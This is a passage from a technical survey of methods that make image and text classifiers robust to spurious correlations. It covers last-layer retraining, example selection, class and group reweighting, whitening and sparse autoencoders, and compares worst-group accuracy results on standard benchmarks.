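AFR also has a penalty that keeps the new last layer close to the old one. It uses WGA on a group-labelled validation set to choose the penalty, $\gamma$ and the stopping point. But the choice of $\gamma$ doesn't matter much on Waterbirds, where every value between 0 and 30 clearly improved on ERM. Five group-labelled images were enough to tune AFR to nearly its best WGA there, while DFR did worse than ERM when fitted to the same five. With more labels, DFR overtook AFR on CelebA.

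The method also worked on chest X-rays from two sources, with the source as the spurious feature. WGA rose from 4.4% to 56.0%, close to DFR's 59.8%. Mean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%, so the correction made the classifier much less accurate on the majority.

AFR does less well on CelebA, with a WGA of 82.0%, because blond men and blond women are the two groups the base model classifies worst. AFR gives both more weight, and there are 16 times as many blond women as blond men. Blond men get too little weight with $\gamma=0$, while with $\gamma=4$ blond women get so much that accuracy on dark-haired people drops.

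A different formula would probably not solve this. "Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting", which introduced AFR, describes training a neural network to find any function of the class and the base model's prediction that would balance the groups. The network failed to find one on CelebA.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar's *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF) picks a small number of examples instead of weighting all of them. From the held-out examples $X$, it chooses the set

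$$D=\underset{S\subseteq X,\;|S|=n}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{x\in S} c\big(f(x),g(x)\big),$$

which means scoring every example by $c$ and keeping the $n$ with the highest scores. In the version that did best overall, $f$ is the finished base model and $g$ is a copy saved 10%, 20% or 50% of the way through training. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted probabilities, $\sum_y f_y\ln(f_y/g_y)$, which is large when the two models disagree. If the finished model gives "waterbird" 90% and the earlier copy gives it 50%, the score is 0.37. If they give 95% and 90%, it is 0.017.

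This rule doesn't use class labels either, so only the $n$ chosen examples need labelling. SELF then continues training the existing last layer on them, sampling the classes equally often. LaBonte and colleagues tried 20, 100 and 500 examples and say that SELF needs less than 3% of the held-out class labels. This can't be true of Waterbirds alone, because 20 of its 600 held-out images is 3.3%.

A linear model shows why disagreement should point to minority examples. Let the score for an example be $\alpha c+\beta s$, where $c$ is the evidence from the core feature and $s$ the evidence from the spurious one. Suppose the earlier copy has weights $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ with the same sum. The two scores then differ by

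$$|\beta-\beta'|\,|c-s| .$$

The difference is larger on minority examples, where $c$ and $s$ have opposite signs and add up, than on majority examples, where they have the same sign and partly cancel. With strengths of 3 and 2, it is proportional to $3 + 2 = 5$ for a minority example and $3 - 2 = 1$ for a majority one.

The argument holds whichever of the two models relies more on the spurious feature. This matters on CivilComments, where WGA falls during training, so the earlier copy is the less biased one. There, choosing examples by disagreement gave a WGA of 79.1%, against 62.7% when LaBonte and colleagues chose the examples with the highest loss under the finished model. The model classified fewer than 1% of these high-loss examples correctly even after its last layer was finetuned, so many of them seem to have been too hard to learn from. But on MultiNLI, choosing by loss did slightly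 better (72.2% against 70.7%).

SELF's settings also depend on group labels, because LaBonte and colleagues chose $n$, the learning rate and the earlier copy by WGA on the other half of the validation set. To see how many labels this takes, they cut the annotations to 1%, which left 6 labeled images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. They report that SELF held up well, and better than DFR fitted with equally few labels.

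A random sample of 99 CelebA images contains about one blond man, too few to tell good settings from bad ones. If SELF did well anyway, most of the settings in the search were probably acceptable. The test is therefore better evidence that SELF is easy to tune than that 99 labels are enough for model selection in general.

### Choosing the model without group labels

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) introduces EVaLS, a method that aims to avoid group labels for model selection as well. EVaLS splits the validation set in half. From one half, it takes the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss examples in each class and refits the last layer on them. The high-loss examples serve as a proxy for the minority groups and the low-loss examples for the majority groups.

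The right value of $k$ depends on how well the loss separates the groups. To choose $k$, EVaLS divides the other half into *environments*, parts with different distributions, using a 2021 method by Creager and colleagues. This method uses the base model's predictions to find the two parts that most strongly violate the principle that one classifier should be best for both. In a two-class problem, dividing each part by class gives four environments. EVaLS keeps the version of the last layer whose accuracy on its worst environment is highest.

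This worked about as well as true group labels on the image datasets. The table shows the WGA Ghaznavi and colleagues got with each kind of model selection, using the same loss-based sampling each time. UrbanCars contains car pictures with two spurious features, only one of which has labels.

| Model selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| True group labels | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
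| Inferred environments | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |

The CelebA result also limits what can be concluded from AFR's difficulty there. EVaLS uses only the class and the base model's loss, yet it came within a point of the 86% that last-layer retraining reached with group-balanced weights. High WGA therefore doesn't seem to require exact group balance, which may be impossible to achieve without group labels.

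Environments help only if they differ in their mix of groups. On datasets with strong spurious correlations, a minority group's share of its class differed between the two environments by an average of 28.7 percentage points. The difference was only 0.8 points for the rarer class of CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the MultiNLI classes. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore treat both text datasets as outside the scope of EVaLS. But they needed group labels to measure these differences, so someone without them can't easily tell whether a new dataset resembles CelebA or MultiNLI.

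Group labels can also mislead when they mark the wrong spurious feature. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with two spurious features, the style of an added picture and its colour, and provided group labels only for style. As the correlation between colour and class grew stronger, DFR did increasingly worse than the other two methods. EVaLS without group labels did better than the version that used the style labels for selection.

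### Balancing only the classes

The simplest method is to set aside some data and refit the last layer on it, sampling the classes equally often. This requires only class labels. LaBonte and colleagues used fixed settings, so they did not use group labels to select a model either.

The effect of class balancing on group balance depends on the dataset. The table shows how class balancing changes one hard group's share of each validation set, calculated from the group sizes. It also shows the WGA that LaBonte and colleagues got by retraining on half of that set.

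| Hard group | Share before | Share after | WGA, unbalanced | WGA, class-balanced | WGA, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 11.1% | 25.0% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.9% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| Toxic comments with a mention (CivilComments) | 6.5% | 29.1% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| Entailments with a negation (MultiNLI) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

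On Waterbirds, each class in the validation set is already split evenly between the two backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CivilComments, class balancing nearly balances the groups, because the main imbalance is between toxic and non-toxic comments. On both datasets, class balancing matches DFR to within 2 points. On MultiNLI, the classes are already equally common, so class balancing has no effect.

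On CelebA, balancing the classes raises WGA by 32 points even though blond men are still only 3% of the data afterward, so this gain needs a different explanation. Balancing doesn't change the proportion of men among blond people. If the last layer models the class probabilities well, balancing mainly adds a constant to the score for "blond", here $\ln(16{,}811/3{,}056)\approx 1.7$, and leaves the weights on gender-related features unchanged. The classifier then predicts "blond" more often for both men and women, so it classifies many more blond men correctly. WGA on CelebA can therefore probably rise a good deal while the classifier relies on gender nearly as much as before.

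The experiment in which LaBonte and colleagues replaced worst-group examples with others of the same class separates the two effects. All the runs in this table had balanced classes except ERM:

| Worst-group examples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no retraining | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
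| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |

On CivilComments, nearly all of the gain appears with 2.5% of the worst-group examples, so it must come from balancing the classes. On Waterbirds, nearly all of it comes from the worst-group examples. LaBonte and colleagues report that the first quarter of these examples provides 67% of the gain on average, which obscures this difference. That average also doesn't match their figures for the separate datasets, which range from 7% on Waterbirds to 95% on CivilComments and average 56%.

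Class-balanced retraining doesn't require extra data or labels, so LaBonte and colleagues call it a "free lunch". They trained a base model on 95% of the training set and refitted its last layer on the remaining 5%, balancing the classes at both stages. Compared with class-balanced ERM on the whole set, this raised WGA from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments. WGA stayed at about 72% on Waterbirds and fell from 67.4% to 64.4% on MultiNLI, where ERM still benefits from more data.

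### What each method used

The next table lists the methods by the group information they used, with the WGA that their developers report. "Validation" means half of the validation set, except for Spread Spurious Attribute, which took its group labels from 5% of the whole validation set. The table omits CivilComments because the papers define its groups differently.

| Method | Data for fitting | Group labels to fit | Group labels to select | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
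|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROIS | Validation | Yes | Yes | 90.9% | 88.5% | 77.4% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Training, 5% of validation | Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% |
| SELF | Validation | No | Yes | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| AFR | 20% of training | No | Yes | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| EVaLS, true groups | Validation | No | Yes | 89.4% | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| EVaLS | Validation | No | No | 88.4% | 85.3% | – |
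| Class-balanced | Validation | No | No | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| Class-balanced | 5% of training | No | No | 72.4% | 74.1% | 64.4% |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, the two methods that fit with group labels score highest. On Waterbirds the labels seem to make no difference, and the last two rows show why. The same class-balanced retraining got 92.6% with validation images and 72.4% with training images. LaBonte and colleagues also report 77.4% for the best of four splits of the training data. At least 15 points therefore come from using the validation set, in which the background doesn't predict the class. AFR's 90.4% is more impressive than it looks, because AFR fitted its last layer to training images only.

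Group labels used for tuning can also account for part of a score. As a check on SELF, LaBonte and colleagues replaced its selection rule with a random choice of examples. On CelebA, this got 80.2%, more than 6 points above class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set. A random choice uses no information about groups, but they had tuned the random version by WGA on group-labelled data and had not tuned class-balanced retraining. Tuning is therefore a likely source of the difference, although the random version varied by 6 points between runs and also started from the old last layer.

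### Why does retraining on unbalanced data help?

The "free lunch" is puzzling because a random 5% of the training data has the same mix of groups as the rest. Hill and colleagues first suspected that neural collapse was the cause. The training features of each class would shrink to a point dominated by the majority group, which would bias the last layer. On held-out features, gradient descent would instead approach the widest-margin boundary between the classes, which under some conditions is also the best boundary for the worst group.

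Tests by Hill and colleagues contradicted both halves of this explanation. The researchers found no collapse within the usual training time. They also found that the last layer approached the widest-margin boundary extremely slowly, and that the size of the margin was only weakly related to accuracy on the groups.

They instead credit better group balance, which can come from the composition of the held-out data or from the weights. When retraining and ERM had the same amount of data with the same balance, their WGAs had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On this account, class-balanced retraining and AFR both work by balancing the groups indirectly.

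Results from LaBonte and colleagues support this. Without any class balancing, they compared retraining on held-out data with ERM on the training and held-out data together:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all the data | 81.6% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 69.1% |
| Unbalanced retraining | 87.5% | 45.4% | 54.7% | 64.5% |

Retraining clearly helped only on Waterbirds, the one dataset whose held-out images have a better mix of groups than its training images. So retraining on unbalanced data does little by itself, and the "free lunch" gains come from balancing the classes during retraining.

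Balancing the classes during ERM isn't enough. On CivilComments, class-balanced ERM had a WGA of 60.2%. Refitting its last layer with balanced classes gave 61.9% on the same training data and 77.9% on held-out data. Memorization probably explains much of the difference, because a memorized example's effect on the last layer is still tiny after class balancing multiplies it by eight.

But group balance doesn't explain everything. On CelebA, blond men made up only 2% of the set SELF chose by disagreement and 25% of the set it chose by loss, yet the two sets led to similar WGA. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that which examples a method picks from each group also matters. The shift towards answering "blond" may be another part of the explanation, since SELF balances the classes whichever examples it picks.

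### How large should the weights be?

Class balancing normally weights each rare-class example by the ratio of the class sizes, $\pi_-/\pi_+$, where $\pi_+$ is the rare class's share of the data and $\pi_-$ is the common class's. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) show in *Thumb on the Scale* that this ratio is too small when the last layer has many features and is trained on few examples.

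They analysed two classes whose features follow Gaussian distributions with different means, and a last layer fitted by squared loss. Let $\delta$ be the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight that makes the two classes equally accurate is

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta},\qquad \delta<2\pi_+ .$$

It also gives the lowest error on the worse class, as long as raising the weight always lowers the error on the rare class and raises it on the common one. When there are many more examples than features, $\delta$ is close to 0 and the formula reduces to the usual ratio. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature ($\delta=0.2$), the usual weight is 4 but the best one is $4+3\times 0.2/0.2=7$.

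As $\delta$ approaches 0.4 in this example, the best weight grows without limit. Above 0.4, the rare class stays the less accurate one at any weight. Weighting can therefore fail just because the held-out set is too small.

Discarding examples from the common class also equalizes the errors in this model, but at a higher level. In the example, it removes 60% of the data, which raises $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.5. Stromberg and colleagues find that this disadvantage grows as data become scarcer. Their finding agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' result that discarding did badly with few minority examples, and is another reason to doubt Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion that discarding works much better than keeping all the data.

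ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and half of CelebA's validation set has 9,934 images, so $\delta$ is about 0.21. The formula then gives blond people a weight of about 15, compared with the usual 5.5. But real features overlap, and Stromberg and colleagues replace the raw feature count with a smaller effective number, which lowers the result. DFR's balanced Waterbirds set has only 532 images, so by the raw count $\delta$ is almost 4, far outside the formula's range.

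The analysis also covers only class weights. The same framework allows group weights, but Stromberg and colleagues did not work those out. Anyone with class labels can tune a class weight by raising it until the classifier is equally accurate on both classes. Tuning a weight for blond men also requires knowing which of the blond people are men.

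## When do the learned features limit the correction?

Last-layer retraining assumes that some weighted sum of the frozen features tracks the core feature and ignores the spurious one. Such a sum may not exist if the network never learned the core feature, as seems to have happened with cars and trucks when the digit above them always matched the label. It also may not exist if the network learned both features but encoded them in the same activations.

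Mixing alone doesn't make correction impossible. Let $c$ and $s$ be the strength of the core and spurious evidence in an image, and suppose the network has only two features, $\phi_1=c+s$ and $\phi_2=c+0.8s$. Both respond to both cues, yet a last layer with weights of −4 and 5 recovers the core evidence exactly:

$$-4\,(c+s)+5\,(c+0.8s)=c .$$

The large weights also amplify any independent noise in the features, so the score contains $\sqrt{4^2+5^2}\approx 6.4$ times as much noise as a single feature. DFR's penalty discourages such weights too. The more alike the mixtures are, the harder it is to separate the cues with a few hundred examples. If every feature mixes the cues in the same proportion, no linear layer can separate them.

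### What makes the features good?

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to measure feature quality. They trained networks in many ways, refitted each network's last layer on group-balanced validation data, and compared the resulting WGA. Because every network gets a good last layer, the remaining differences should come from the features.

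The training method made little difference after DFR. On Waterbirds, DFR raised ERM's WGA from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across four image datasets and two text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points when both were followed by DFR. DFR also didn't improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images whose validation set was more recent than the training set. Group DRO's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from better weights in the last layer.

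The same applies to the penalty on large weights. On CelebA, training without this penalty gave the lowest WGA before DFR, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest WGA after DFR.

Architecture and pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images and a set of chest X-rays. On all but the X-rays, WGA after DFR rose roughly linearly with the base model's accuracy at the training mix. ConvNext Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% WGA on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 had reached 92.9% and 88.3%, so the better base model added about 4 points on each.

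Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) reported in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are more robust than convolutional networks if their pretraining dataset is large enough. Izmailov and colleagues found no such difference. They quote a WGA of 89.3% for a transformer on Waterbirds without DFR, and their convolutional network, ConvNext Large, got 88.9%. Both networks had large-scale pretraining, which is a likelier cause of their robustness than architecture.

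Waterbirds is also a weak test of whether biased training preserves the core feature, because pretraining already provides useful bird features. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with no training on Waterbirds before DFR, reached a WGA of 88.2% after DFR fitted its last layer. With ConvNext Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which has many of the bird species as classes, WGA was 94.0% without training on Waterbirds before DFR and 94.3% with it.

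Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning. Training improved the features on the other datasets, though on CelebA the best network without this training still reached 88.3%. Starting from random weights gave poor results on Waterbirds and the satellite images, and somewhat lower WGA on CelebA.

Altering the training images can damage the features. MixUp, which blends pairs of images, lowered WGA after DFR from 42% to 30% on the satellite images. Random Erasing, which blanks out a block of each image, lowered it on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the block covers the whole bird more often than the whole background, which would make the network rely more on the background. Their evidence is slight, since the background could be decoded from the features with a WGA of 91.8% after Random Erasing and 91.4% without it, and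 the second figure varied by 0.5 points between runs.

### A test on skin lesions

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant images do.

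One of the four groups was therefore empty, and Le and colleagues filled it by adding patches to 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. This gave them a balanced set of 240 images, 60 from each group. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM and then refitted its last layer. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs.

| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
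| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy (WGA) rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before the correction. After the correction, benign lesions without a patch became the worst group, so WGA by the usual definition rose only to 77.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

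The gaps within each class also cast doubt on whether the ERM network took a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. If it had, it should have been less accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without one, but its accuracy was about the same on both. After DFR, accuracy was higher on images with a patch in both classes, by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 for benign ones.

The added patches may explain this. Every patch on a malignant image was artificial and every patch on a benign image was real, so a classifier that could tell artificial patches from real ones would do well on both groups. In that case, the balanced set contained a new spurious correlation. Le and colleagues did not test for this, but it is a risk whenever someone fills an empty group with edited images.

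Le and colleagues looked instead at the weights and at activation maps, which show where in an image the evidence for an answer comes from. DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. They take this to mean that DFR found many irrelevant features. But an $\ell_1$ penalty also drops features that duplicate others, so a zero weight is weak evidence of irrelevance.

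The activation maps showed that DFR shifted attention from the patch to the lesion, though the patch still contributed in some images. Each neuron produces one of the numbers in $\phi(x)$. Some neurons responded only to lesions and others mainly to patches or other irrelevant areas, and DFR handled both kinds well. It also kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

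A neuron that switches is a worse problem than the mixtures $c+s$ and $c+0.8s$. When a patch is present, the neuron's output no longer contains the evidence from the lesion, so reweighting can't recover it. How much such neurons matter is unclear, because Le and colleagues show only a few examples and warn that activation maps may be inaccurate. This kind of partial separation occurs in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its degree varies with the architecture.

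### How averaging mixes the cues

Changing one cue and observing the output is a more direct test of reliance. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, did this with stacked pictures like those in the Dominoes experiment. They replaced either the core half or the spurious half with the same half of another image, and measured the size of the change in the output, $E_{\text{core}}$ or $E_{\text{spu}}$. Their *core effect percentage* is the average of

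$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}}\times 100\% .$$

It was 69.9% for an ERM network and 81.6% after DFR. A network trained on pictures without the spurious correlation scored 95.6%, so DFR closed a little under half of the gap.

Chew and Wang attribute much of the remaining reliance to *global average pooling*. A convolutional network computes each feature at every location in a grid over the image, and global average pooling averages those values into a single number. Before averaging, most locations responded almost entirely to one half of the picture. The grid as a whole responded about equally to both halves, so averaging mixed evidence that had been separate.

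Their method replaces the plain average of each feature with a weighted one,

$$h_j=\sum_{u,v} a_j(u,v)\,A_j(u,v),$$

where $A_j(u,v)$ is the value of feature $j$ at grid location $(u,v)$. A small attention module computes the weights $a_j(u,v)$ separately for each image, so it can ignore the spurious half. Chew and Wang train this module and the last layer together on a group-balanced set, so the method needs the same kind of data and labels as DFR.

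The core effect percentage rose to 95.2%, nearly matching the network trained without the correlation. Extra flexibility alone helped much less, as retraining the last convolutional layer as well gave 85.7% and adding another layer after the average gave 83.0%. Chew and Wang also report that their method consistently beat DFR on six benchmark datasets.

Stacked pictures are an ideal case for this method because the two cues never overlap. A bird and its background are also mostly in different parts of the image. The method has less spatial separation to use when the spurious cue covers the same area as the core feature, as a colour cast does.

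### Using the rest of the network

If the final features are poor, earlier layers may contain better ones. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that reliance on a spurious feature arises across multiple layers. Earlier blocks of layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later blocks mostly by losing information about the core feature.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore fitted the last layer to features from the whole network. Their method, H2T-DFR, has three steps:

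1. Train the base model by ERM, as in DFR.
2. Join the features from all layers into one long list and fit a linear layer to it on group-balanced data. A *group lasso* penalty treats all the weights attached to one feature as a unit, so it pushes whole features towards zero. Keep the features with the largest weights.
3. Fit a new linear layer to the selected features on group-balanced validation data.

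The method needs group labels, as DFR does. It is unclear whether it needs them on the training data, because Hameed and colleagues say in one place that step 2 uses balanced training data and in another that it uses balanced validation data. They compared WGA with DFR over five runs, using ResNet-50. HAM10000 is another collection of skin-lesion images.

| Dataset | DFR | H2T-DFR |
|---|---|---|
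| CelebA | 86.0% ± 0.7 | 88.6% ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.9% ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 | 67.3% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.8 |

H2T-DFR shows a clear gain only on CelebA, and the size of that gain depends on the baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 88.3% there with ordinary DFR, about the same as H2T-DFR. On HAM10000 the difference is within the variation between runs, and on Waterbirds H2T-DFR did worse. The all-layer version also has more settings to tune.

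The selected features came mostly from the later layers, so the earlier layers seem to contain little additional useful information. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more came from the early layers. They attribute this to strong spurious features in those layers, which would fit the finding that earlier blocks do most of the encoding.

Removing connections inside the network can change the features themselves. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) looks for a *subnetwork*, a subset of the trained weights that classifies without the spurious feature. Its method, PRUSC, freezes all the weights and gives each one an adjustable score that determines whether to keep it. A penalty on the sum of the scores removes weights that the task doesn't need.

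This alone would not remove the right ones, because the spurious feature helps on the training data. PRUSC therefore clusters the training images by their final features. In a CelebA network trained to recognize hair colour, such clusters tended to match attributes like gender, age or beard, although the network was never given labels for them. PRUSC then trains the scores with a *contrastive loss*, which pulls images of the same class together and breaks up the clusters.

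PRUSC needs class labels but no group labels for either training or validation. It also works on a network that classifies every training image correctly, which leaves no mistakes for other methods to learn from. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert report higher WGA than every other method without group labels on CelebA, Waterbirds and ISIC, and results competitive with methods that use them. The main advantage over DFR is therefore that PRUSC needs no group labels. However, PRUSC depends on the spurious feature forming clusters, which is hard to verify when that feature is unknown.

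### Rescaling the features

A linear layer can also favour the spurious feature just because that feature varies more. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) address this by whitening the features before fitting the layer. *Whitening* re-expresses the features along uncorrelated directions and scales each direction to a variance of 1.

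To see why this matters, take a last layer with a penalty $\tau\lVert w\rVert^2$ on its weights. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along direction $k$, and let $v_k$ be the change in the score when the features move one standard deviation along it. The penalty is then

$$\tau\lVert w\rVert^2=\tau\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Using a direction with a large variance therefore costs little.

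Suppose the core cue is about $+1$ or $-1$ and always matches the label, while the spurious cue is about $+5$ or $-5$ and matches it 90% of the time. With a little noise in both (standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5), and both classes equally common, the covariance matrix from Holstege and colleagues' model is

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 4\\ 4 & 25.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variances of the core and spurious cues, and the off-diagonal entry, 4, reflects their correlation. The direction with the largest variance, 25.9, is $(0.16,\,0.99)$, which is almost purely spurious. The other direction, $(0.99,\,-0.16)$, is almost purely core and has a variance of only 0.37, so its squared weight must be about 70 times as large to have the same effect on the score.

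With squared loss, which is easier to solve by hand than logistic loss, the best weights are $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}b$, where $b=(1,4)$ holds the covariance of each cue with the label. At $\tau=1$, the spurious cue gets a weight of 0.11 and the other cue gets 0.28. The spurious cue is five times as large, however, so it still determines the prediction whenever the two disagree.

After whitening, the penalty shrinks all directions equally. In the original coordinates, the weights become $\Sigma^{-1}b/(1+\tau)$, or 0.49 and 0.002. The table compares the three ways of preparing the features. Standardizing means scaling each cue separately, as DFR does. The last column is the score of a minority example with true label $+1$.

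| Preparation | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.55 | −0.27 |
| Standardizing | 0.40 | 0.24 | +0.16 |
| Whitening | 0.49 | 0.01 | +0.48 |

Whitening works here because the core cue is the better predictor, and the classifier relied on the spurious cue only because of the penalty. It would not have corrected the earlier two-cue classifier, where the spurious cue was the better predictor.

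Whitening needs no group labels or extra examples. On Waterbirds, it raised the WGA of a class-balanced last layer by 13.5 points over unchanged features and 23.6 points over standardized ones. Standardizing therefore lowered WGA by about 10 points, unlike in the two-cue example. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and may even be needed for the task.

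Adding whitening to DFR gave a significant gain only on Waterbirds. DFR's balanced data already remove most of the reason to use the spurious feature, so whitening has less to correct.

Small balanced sets also make whitening harder. With 532 images and 2,048 features, the estimated variance is zero in at least 1,517 directions and unreliable in many others. Dividing by a very small estimate magnifies noise, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances with a standard statistical correction before whitening.

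### Splitting features with a sparse autoencoder

After whitening, the last layer still determines which directions are used. If someone can label the cue in a few images, another option is to find the parts of the representation that encode the cue and switch them off. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) does this after splitting mixed features into more specific ones.

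A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that converts the features into a longer list of numbers, then reconstructs the features from that list. A penalty keeps most of the numbers at or near zero for any one image, which encourages each to stand for something specific. Ahsan and colleagues train the autoencoder on the base model's features, then use the labelled images to calculate how strongly each number correlates with the presence of the cue. They set the 1% with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the features and pass them to the base model's unchanged last layer.

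The table shows WGA with 25 and 200 labelled images per group. AlexNet is an older and weaker image network than ResNet-50.

| Dataset and network | ERM | DFR, 25 | Autoencoder, 25 | DFR, 200 | Autoencoder, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
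| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

With 25 images per group, the autoencoder did better than DFR in three of the four cases, including by 54 points on ISIC with ResNet-50. In that case, DFR had to fit thousands of weights to 100 images and did worse than the uncorrected network. With 200 images per group, the two methods were about equal on ResNet-50, and DFR was ahead on AlexNet. So the autoencoder mainly reduces the number of labels needed, though not on every network.

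The DFR results also look weak. With 200 images per group, DFR got 83.4% on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, while Kirichenko and colleagues got 92.9% with 133. The test sets have only 100 images per group, so an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 4 points, and the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

Unlike DFR, the autoencoder can also work with labelled images from a single class. The label is constant within a class, so if a number correlates with the patch there, it can't be just because patches occur with benign lesions. Using only benign images, 25 with a patch and 25 without, Ahsan and colleagues got a WGA of 74.3% on ISIC with ResNet-50, nearly the same as with all four groups. With this approach, Le and colleagues would not have needed to add artificial patches to malignant images for the correction, although they would still have needed some to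 measure accuracy on that group.

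## What other ways are there to correct a trained classifier?

Delzer and Bender compare DFR with four methods that intervene elsewhere than in the last layer: in the training objective, in the activations of a layer, or in the training images. *Activations* are the numbers that a layer computes for an image, such as the 2,048 features that ResNet-50 passes to its last layer. The methods also differ in the labels and examples they need, leaving aside those used for tuning:

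| Method | What it changes | Labels for the spurious feature | Examples it can't do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Last layer | For the balanced set | Some from every group |
| Group DRO | All layers | For all training data | Some from every group |
| P-ClArC | Activations in one layer | For a sample from one class | One class with and without the cue |
| RR-ClArC | Weights, through a penalty | For a sample from one class | One class with and without the cue |
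| CFKD | Training images | None | Some from each class |

### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Group DRO trains a network to have the lowest possible loss on its worst group. If $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, the objective has two equivalent forms,

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\,\max_q\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The forms are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. The second form shows what the method protects against. A network with a low value does well on any mixture of the groups, including mixtures very different from the training data.

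The training algorithm keeps a running weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with a high loss,

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_k q_k\,e^{\eta L_k}},$$

and then updates the network, with each group's loss counting in proportion to $q_g$. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights, and the losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 1.2 for landbirds on water, 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. With a step size of $\eta=0.5$, the weights become 0.16, 0.27, 0.41 and 0.17. If the losses stayed the same, waterbirds on land would have a weight of 0.57 after the second step.

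An earlier algorithm trained only on the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Training with group weights that change gradually avoids abrupt switches between groups and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

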